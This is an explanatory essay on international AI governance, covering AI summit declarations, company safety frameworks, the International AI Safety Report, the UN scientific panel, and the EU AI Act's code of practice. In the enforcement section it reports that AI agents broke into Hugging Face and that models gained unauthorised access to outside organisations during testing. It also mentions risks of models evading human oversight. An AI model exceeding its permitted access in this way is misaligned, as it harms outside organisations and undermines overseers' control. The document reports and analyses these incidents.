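The United States and China have also discussed AI risk with other countries at four summits, the first held in Britain in November 2023. There, both governments signed a warning that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the fourth, in New Delhi in February 2026, both endorsed a declaration that contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". The first summit also led to a scientific review, the *International AI Safety Report*, which has continued to describe those dangers while the summits turned to other subjects.

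### Four summit texts

| Summit | What governments wrote about severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", with special concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and control of AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight; a plan to identify thresholds | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China |
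| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on AI ethics, at a summit mostly about economic opportunity | China, among others | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None named; only "potential security aspects" | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power |

The Bletchley wording was strong but committed the signatories to little. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and then write their own policies, classifying risks according to "national circumstances". The US and China could therefore agree that the danger existed without agreeing how much of it to tolerate, as in Sunstein's example of freedom of speech.

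The Seoul summit produced more specific language. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a short declaration by leaders and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the Paris summit. Their examples did not include cyberattacks, the danger that most worried governments in 2026. China signed neither text, though *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future. The more specific language may have deterred China, but China is also unlikely to have wanted to sign the leaders' promise to promote "democratic values".

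The plan for thresholds seems to have lapsed before the Paris summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a summit dominated by huge investment announcements and mentions no such proposals. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. Vice President JD Vance complained of "hand-wringing about safety", attacked European digital laws, argued that restrictions would paralyse a promising technology, and warned against ideological bias in AI. Kraus explains that some Republicans hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, so part of the disagreement was about which harms the term covers. A text with more about weapons and less about ethics would have met the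 British complaint and perhaps some of the American one.

Kraus holds the Trump administration responsible for much of the change but points out that France, the host in Paris, had changed its position before Trump returned to office. In 2022 France proposed that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose models. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. In between, ChatGPT had appeared and French founders had started Mistral, which gave France an AI company of its own to protect. One of those founders, the former minister Cédric O, warned that the costs of the Act could kill the company.

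The endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration include Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The declaration is mostly about access to AI, skills, energy and economic growth, and in it governments "take note" of a series of voluntary initiatives. Critics thought it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). That criticism is fair with regard to severe risks, but many of the endorsers worry instead about being left behind by the technology. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America is probably still below 10%. India's minister for electronics, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness".

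The broad wording also made the declaration acceptable to the United States, which had refused to sign the one in Paris. Whether that was worth the loss of content depends on how governments use the summits next. They agreed the declaration in February 2026, two months before Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed the US and Chinese governments, so the summits have not yet had to respond to that model.

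### What companies promised at Seoul

The most concrete promises at Seoul came from companies. Twenty eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

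The easiest part of the promise to check is whether a company has published a safety framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at one stage showed eleven companies with a framework and seven with nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) records that the total had reached twelve by May 2025. It had apparently not changed by November, when *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had still not kept the promise.

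The twelve published frameworks were uneven in quality. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them against 65 criteria and found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word. The companies could have scored much higher by adopting practices already in use. One that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

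It is harder to establish whether companies follow their frameworks, because outsiders rarely see the evidence. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have promised to commission reviews of their compliance. The companies' pledge not to build a model whose risks they cannot contain has held up worst. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 no longer contains an unconditional promise to stop, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both leave room to respond to less careful rivals. These policies are hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording, which made no exception for competition. A company could reply that it still complies with the letter of the pledge, since each signatory sets its own thresholds and may raise them, but in that case the pledge had very little force from the start.

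No government can enforce these commitments, but they probably still had some effect. Only a few developers had a framework before Seoul, and the shared deadline made it embarrassing for the others not to have one. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that the new commitments companies made in New Delhi concerned evidence about how people use AI. That evidence is useful, but it gives no company a reason to hold back a dangerous model.

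### How the report handles disagreement

Britain, as host of the Bletchley summit, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* and asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. His team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It also issued an update on AI capabilities and their risks in October 2025 and another on safeguards and risk management that November. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the team had decided that the field moves too fast for one report a year.

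The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for handling disputes over the first edition. Each country at Bletchley nominates one member of an advisory panel, as does the United Nations. The panel meets at least twice to comment on drafts, and the chair and his staff try to bring its members to a consensus. If that fails, the chair decides. He has the final say on the report's scope, writers and exact wording. The staff then send round a nearly final version, and any member who still disagrees may have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The writers must also state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and make no policy recommendations.

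At Bandung, Zhou had said that a dispute could be handled by using loose wording or by putting both motions on record. Summit delegates mostly choose loose wording, because a government that dislikes a sentence can refuse to sign until it is changed. Members of an advisory panel can't block a sentence this way, but they can have their disagreement recorded in a footnote.

This gives Bengio a great deal of power, and he is not neutral in public. Speaking for himself, he told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. A sceptic may suspect that his views affect how the report describes the evidence. The ban on recommendations does not rule this out, because a writer can also influence readers by choosing which findings to include. The footnotes are the main protection, but they only work if panel members use them.

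*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) kept roughly the same division of labour. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the panel gave technical feedback without endorsing any policy. The writers also narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well, which the writers now leave largely to the UN's panel. This takes some of the most politically contested harms out of the report, and people who regard discrimination as AI's main danger have some reason to feel pushed aside.

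### Two contested questions

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will improve, so the 2026 International AI Safety Report does not offer a single forecast. According to the report, progress between now and 2030 could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates, or "accelerate dramatically". For example, shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it. Readers can therefore watch for evidence that favours one path over another. To make the possibilities more specific, the report draws on scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute.

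A range from plateau to dramatic acceleration counts against some policies, even though it excludes almost nothing as a prediction. For example, a government's plan may work only if progress slows, but leading researchers consider the other two paths plausible too.

The other example is whether current models give beginners real help with biological weapons, which is a sensitive question because a firm yes would be an accusation against products already on sale. The International AI Safety Report states that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. People who think the danger is exaggerated can accept this wording, since failing to rule something out is not evidence that it happens, and so can people who take the danger seriously.

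A minister cannot tell from such wording how likely the help is or how many attackers could use it. The International AI Safety Report describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Who backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries, including China, Britain, India, France and Japan, nominated panel members for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. Nominating an expert is a modest form of support, since neither the panel nor the governments endorse the report's conclusions.

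Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to support the February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. A July 2025 list of the report's panel had included Abby Warren, a lawyer from the US Commerce Department, and every other country on that list was still on the panel in February. It is unclear whether US officials objected to something in the text or simply wanted less to do with international work on AI risk. Less than three weeks after the report was published, the US government endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

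The Trump administration's withdrawal did little damage to the report as research. Academics from Stanford, MIT and Princeton helped write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers. The administration mainly gave up its chance to comment on drafts and record a dissent. The damage to the report's authority is harder to judge. The report is meant to give governments a common set of facts, and the government with the most influence over leading AI companies no longer takes part.

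### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second scientific body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments would discuss its findings. China has long preferred the UN as a forum. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a study for the World Internet Conference, argues for a global system centred on the UN. Zeng was also listed as China's nominee on the 2025 panel for Bengio's report.

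| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Emerging risks of the most capable general-purpose models | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in general |
| Who chooses the experts | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| US position | Nominated an adviser for 2025, none for 2026 | Voted against appointing the members |
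| Published so far | An interim report, two full editions and two updates | A preliminary report |

The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Better evidence from the panel would not have answered this objection, because it concerned the UN's authority. Kratsios took the same position on the talks with China in September.

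Supporters of the panel also disagreed among themselves. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would make its rules. They wanted the UN to provide only administrative support. Before the vote, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed letting an advisory council amend the wording of reports by a two-thirds majority, with notes for dissenting opinions. Such votes would give the council a stake in the result and let a two-thirds majority rewrite a scientific finding, which no group of governments can do to Bengio's text.

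The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue was due to open in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains, among them the economy, security, human rights and child safety. The panel described the same dilemma as Bengio's team, that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, which is not very surprising since Bengio co-chairs the panel. At the launch, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". The word "catastrophic" had disappeared from the summit declarations, and its return at a UN event was as the opinion of one co-chair. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, was more concerned that the forces driving AI forward would not deliver its benefits.

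Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* objected that part of the panel's money comes from a private fund that originated in technology wealth. It asked for itemised declarations of each member's interests, like those the European Medicines Agency publishes for its experts. That would cost little and seems worth doing. The Dialogue does not appear to have brought governments much closer. Brookings titled its 23 July briefing for experts *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Two months later, Trump and Xi reached their agreement on a separate dialogue without the UN.

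### Why the report may outlast the declarations

The International AI Safety Report has continued through a change of government in Britain, which pays for much of the work. Britain commissioned it under a Conservative prime minister, and both full editions appeared under Labour. The report also continued after the British institute that provides its secretariat changed its name, and later after the United States left. The summits continued over the same period, but without their risk agenda.

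The International AI Safety Report has been more stable than the summit declarations, probably mainly because no government has to consent to it. Each declaration is negotiated afresh under a new host who chooses the theme, and dozens of governments can bargain over every sentence. The report's chair can finish it over a member's objection, and a country that leaves takes away only one adviser. Governments can also stay involved more easily, since nominating an expert does not commit them to any particular policy. The report's content can change with the evidence without anyone admitting to a reversal, whereas ministers who wrote "catastrophic" in 2023 would have to explain why they had changed their minds or drop the word without explanation.

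The report's record is still short, however, with only two full editions. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat only until the report finds a suitable long-term international home, and Bengio has been the report's only chair. A British budget cut or his retirement could harm the report more than the American withdrawal did. The UN panel would be the obvious successor, but moving the report there would expose it to votes and American hostility, which it has so far avoided.

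A harder objection to answer is that a report without recommendations is easy to ignore. The New Delhi summit supports this. Its declaration does not mention the 2026 edition, although the organisers had planned to showcase it there and Vaishnaw had written one of its forewords. By contrast, ministers at Seoul had welcomed the interim version and resolved to support later ones.

Adding recommendations would probably not have helped. The United States left a report that recommended nothing, and it would have had a better excuse to leave one that recommended regulation. Other governments would also have wanted a say over the text, which would have brought back the bargaining that stripped the declarations of substance. The International AI Safety Report does describe methods that a government could adopt, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or agreeing in advance what a developer must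 do when a model reaches a threshold. Bengio told Transformer that it is now up to policymakers to act, and added that he did not expect treaties from New Delhi.

He hopes informal coordination will follow as the evidence accumulates, but governments have no obligation to respond to the report. They could change that without affecting its independence by promising to reply publicly to each edition, stating which findings they accept and what they intend to do about them. A government that rejected a finding would then have to give its reasons, and other governments could compare them. The UN's pairing of a panel with a Dialogue is a partial step in this direction, although governments can attend a meeting without answering anything.

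## The European Union's code for general-purpose AI models

Unlike the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments can ignore, the EU's AI Act is binding on companies that sell advanced models in the European Union. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. The legislators did not specify exactly which risks count, so independent experts, including Bengio, set them out in a code of practice after nine months of argument with companies, campaigners and governments. The code lists four risks that every signatory must assess and includes a procedure for finding others.

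### How the Act divides the work

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build it into their own products. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, any provider that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread through the products built on the model.

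The Act uses the amount of computation in training as a rough proxy for systemic risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses such risk and falls under these duties. The European Commission can change that number, and can designate other models because of their abilities or number of users. The experts who wrote the code assumed that the duties would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

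Article 55 requires providers of these models to test them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect them against cyberattack. Providers assess their own models, as they would under a company safety framework, but the Commission's AI Office can check their work.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 89 | The AI Office monitors providers, and companies that build on a model can complain about its provider |
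| 90 | A scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model |
| 91 | The Commission can demand documents and information |
| 92 | The AI Office can test the model itself |
| 93 | The Commission can require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The percentage sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before anyone could enforce them.

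Ordinary users have no formal way to start a case against a model's provider. The AI Office's public complaint form excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). People who work for or with a provider can report it anonymously through a separate tool.

### The argument over the list

The Commission appointed independent chairs to write the code. Bengio led the working groups on safety and security with Matthias Samwald and Marietje Schaake. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The drafters also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

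The list of risks changed in every draft before the final text.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may" identify more, such as major accidents or privacy infringements |
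| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of human oversight, now including automated research; harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | Signatories commit to considering others, such as privacy, infrastructure failures and sexual images of children |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Discrimination joins privacy on an optional list |
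| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must draw on a long list of examples and check which ones qualify |

In the first draft, which the European Commission published for comment, the experts asked how to decide whether a risk is systemic. In the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they explained that they had looked for harms that are fast, irreversible or likely to cascade, that major international reports recognise, and that a developer can assess. The AI Office noted that the list might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" has to mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the code.

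Critics thought the second draft already left too much to the companies. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* objected that each provider could judge for itself whether election interference had reached the level that counts. A larger dispute came in March 2025, when the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list. According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they reasoned that people use general-purpose models in ways the developer doesn't know about, so the companies that build products on them should be responsible. Tech Policy Press pointed to a more political reason, reporting that a participant in a workshop on the draft had spoken of the need to reduce requirements on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on innovation.

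The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, had a strong legal reply. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights, and that Recital 110, part of the Act's preamble, mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2025) and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) made similar objections. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups said that, in practice, outside assessors would examine only the risks a company had chosen to identify, and the company could refuse to tell its customers about the rest.

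The drafters' argument about responsibility is weaker than it appears. A developer also can't know what each hacker will do with its model, yet cyberattacks stayed on the list. The drafters had also explained in their second draft that discrimination might start with the model, since a biased model could pass illegal patterns on to many products at once. The better argument for dropping discrimination was that the Act requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker software can discriminate too.

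Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* argued that even the shortened list of four compulsory risks would shut out smaller developers and researchers. The company wanted fewer, while other critics wanted more.

### What the final text requires

The compromise in the final text is mainly in its procedure for risks other than the four it names. Those four are always on a signatory's list. For any other risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out steps that a company must follow.

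Suppose a company is considering whether its new model will discriminate when employers use it to rank job applicants. The code lists non-discrimination among the examples that signatories must draw on, so the company has to consider it. The company then checks whether the risk has the essential characteristics of a systemic risk, one of which is that the harm is specific to the most advanced capabilities. It could conclude that this harm is not, since an old model can also rank applicants unfairly, and drop the risk from its list. The model's large number of users would not be enough to keep the risk there, because the code treats reach as only a contributing characteristic. A critic could answer that employers trust only the best models with such decisions, so the large-scale harm does depend on advanced capabilities. Both conclusions are defensible, and the company is the first to decide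 between them.

This procedure is still better for the critics than the third draft, because a signatory has to consider the wider risks and report its process to the AI Office. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that any company will add a fifth risk.

For each of the four risks the code names, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and proceed only if it is. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Anthropic's public policy has no cyber threshold and OpenAI's has none for manipulation, but both companies signed the code, so they must give the AI Office tiers for those risks.

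The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Its drafters agreed on four subjects but not on a tolerance for any of them. The second draft included a request for tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. The final rules on tiers omit this request, so two companies can set different limits for the same danger and both comply.

One clause also exempts a model from the code's security measures once somebody publishes the parameters of a more capable one. This makes sense for preventing theft, because a thief would download the better model. But a release in Beijing can then relax a company's commitments in Europe, and the clause gives no method for comparing two models when one is better at biology and the other at hacking.

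The list of four risks may not be final either. When enforcement began, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four as dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If the AI Office takes that wording literally, a company that used the code's procedure to exclude discrimination from the risks it addresses may have to defend that decision.

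### Who signed, and what the others owe

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, without explaining the difference. The Commission's list included none of the leading Chinese developers.

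Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules overreach. This is a little surprising, since the safety chapter contains the heaviest duties for a developer of frontier models. The list of risks that had divided the drafters and the campaigners was evidently not why xAI declined to sign the rest.

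The Act binds all of these companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a provider that doesn't adhere to the code must demonstrate compliance by other means, so Meta has to devise its own method of meeting Articles 53 and 55, and xAI has to do so for copyright and transparency. Signing doesn't protect a company from enforcement, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories gain a method that the Commission has already accepted, and probably some goodwill. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The promised leniency did put pressure on companies to sign, though Meta resisted it.

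### When the AI Office disagrees with a provider

The June dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows how the European procedure differs from the American one. Suppose researchers had sent the same jailbreak to the AI Office and officials there, like those in Washington, had found it alarming.

The AI Office would begin by requesting information under Article 91. Anthropic would presumably answer that much weaker models could find the same flaws. If the AI Office found the information insufficient, it could test the model itself under Article 92, which RGPD's *Article 92* reproduces. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The AI Office can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to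 Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and its alerts let scientists raise a danger that officials have missed or would prefer to leave alone.

If the tests raised a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission could require Anthropic to add safeguards under Article 93, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before that, it could hold a formal dialogue with Anthropic, make any commitments Anthropic offered binding, and close the matter. Anthropic settled the real dispute with a new filter and promises in a blog post. In Europe, similar promises could become legal obligations, with fines for breaking them.

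The procedure also gives the company rights it lacked in June, when, by its own account, it received an order without specific details. Article 94 protects a provider's right to be heard, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine. These steps take time, which is a weakness if a dangerous jailbreak is already public. The procedure also does not settle how much risk is acceptable, which the two sides disagreed about in the invented break-in example.

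Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its compliance is proven could hurt more than a fine. That seems right for a company that earns most of the money from its newest model within months of release.

### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mätzler had probably seen the letters, since his firm represents providers. They were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider can be fined for failing to respond or for giving incomplete or misleading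 information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

One set of requests, sent to companies the Commission did not name, asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Much of the early enforcement therefore concerned copyright and paperwork, where it is easy to prove that a document is missing.

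The dispute over severe risk concerns the summer's incidents with AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report of 14 October that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

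Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably in part because the models escaped during testing, while the Act mostly regulates models on the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Signatories of the code also accept that risk management includes development before release. But if a company never sells the model in Europe, it has a good argument that the AI Office has no authority over the model.

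The Commission wants to test the most advanced models itself so that it does not have to rely on the companies' documents for long. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments for these tests and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. It needs more staff to do this. In July 2025 the chairs who wrote the safety chapter backed a proposal for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They complained that nobody was responsible for following developments at the frontier, and they recommended copying UK AISI, which recruits leading researchers with much higher pay and quicker hiring.

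By early December, the public record contained requests for information under these rules, but no formal model evaluations, panel alerts, corrective orders or fines. Four months is a short time for a regulator, but nobody has yet seen how the AI Office would judge a risk that a provider had declared acceptable.

### Member states and the AI Board

The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, including France, Germany and Italy, which had opposed its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission enforces these rules against model providers, so a national government cannot exempt its own companies from rules it thinks too strict, or use them to ban a model it thinks too dangerous. National authorities enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems and keep their powers under other laws, such as the privacy law that Italy used against DeepSeek.

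Governments express their differences through the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The Board and the Commission both confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance. The AI Office must consult the Board before testing a model, but a government that disagrees has no veto. This is the main reason why European governments can disagree about AI risk without blocking one another, whereas in summit negotiations they can block a declaration. It also means that a hesitant Commission could decide not to use its powers, even if some governments were more worried.

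### The delays of 2026

Member states and the European Parliament can still change the law itself, and they did so in 2026 with a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in late July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A few days after the changes took effect, Virkkunen called the Act a "durable framework", although the amendments had just delayed a large part of it.

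The powers over general-purpose models took effect on the date that had been set in 2024, even though the US administration had criticised the code. One likely reason is that the systemic-risk duties fall on a few mostly American developers, while the high-risk rules would have applied to companies across Europe. Postponing the powers at the last moment would also have been embarrassing after the summer's incidents.

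The delay, however, weakens the compromise over the code. The drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list, arguing that the companies building products should be responsible for it. The Act's rules for those companies are largely the high-risk rules, which now start 16 months late. Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant in Europe can still rely on ordinary discrimination law, but the AI Act offers less protection than either side expected in 2025.

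The law became stricter on another subject from the optional list, sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent. The first draft had asked how the code should treat these images, and the second had listed them among the additional risks, but the code did not include them in its four named risks. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X under a different law, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared there. The Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate such material, with effect from 2 December 2026.

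## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The EU could impose its AI rules without asking other governments, but the Council of Europe wanted rules that governments outside Europe would also accept. The Council of Europe is based in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU, and has 46 member states, including the UK, Turkey and Ukraine. Its best-known work is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which people can enforce against member states in a dedicated court. In 2024 it produced the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, the first legally binding international treaty on AI. To get agreement, the negotiators let each government choose how to deal with private companies. By late October 2026 the EU had ratified the treaty, but no individual state had.

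### Two disputes

A committee began studying the idea of a convention in 2019, and its successor began negotiating the text in 2022. The EU took part, as did eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry joined as observers. Jasper Finke, one of the experts who helped shape the treaty, recalled "significant time pressure", according to Digital Watch's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025).

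The larger dispute was over private companies. According to press reports at the time, the United States wanted the treaty to bind public authorities and let each government decide whether to extend it to companies. Congress had passed no general AI law, so wider coverage would have been awkward for the US government. The EU was finishing its AI Act, which binds companies, and had little reason to accept a treaty that left them out. Civil society groups wanted the same rules for governments and companies.

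The other dispute was over national security. Governments wanted to keep intelligence work out of the treaty, while civil society groups opposed a blanket exemption. The EU and the United States disagreed less on this issue because the EU's AI Act also excludes national security.

Negotiators found even minor wording hard to settle. A December 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still had rival options for a line about privacy in the preamble. At least two mentioned a "right to the protection of personal data" and cited the Council's 1981 data protection convention, which the United States has not joined. The final line mentions the protection of personal data but no longer calls it a right, and it cites the 1981 convention only as an example, where applicable.

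### The compromise in Article 3

The member states' foreign ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024. Article 3 handles both disputes (Council of Europe, 2024).

Every party must apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that a city hires to screen benefit claims. For other private activity, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying the main obligations, in Chapters II to VI, directly to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

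The "other appropriate measures" can be quite weak. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty allows them to be administrative or voluntary, although the duty to address the risks is itself binding. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a government that prefers voluntary measures will surely cite it. The clause is therefore only partly an opt-in, because a government can choose whether to accept the detailed obligations for companies but must still deal with companies in some way.

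Article 3 does not require a party to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The exemption depends on an activity's purpose, whoever carries it out. If intelligence officers and a tax office use the same AI system, the treaty still covers the tax work. It also covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. National defence is entirely outside the treaty, as it is under the Council of Europe's founding statute, so the treaty could not have helped with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

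No institution can overrule a party that interprets "national security" too broadly. The US government treated one narrow jailbreak as a security matter in June 2026, and a party that applied the term as broadly could exclude a good deal of AI activity from the convention.

Suppose five organisations use the same software to rank job applicants. The table shows what the treaty would require in Norway and Ukraine if both ratified it. The two countries made opposite choices about companies.

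| Who uses the software | Norway | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| A city council | All the main obligations | All the main obligations |
| A recruitment firm working for the council | All the main obligations | All the main obligations |
| A private bank | All the main obligations | Measures that Ukraine chooses |
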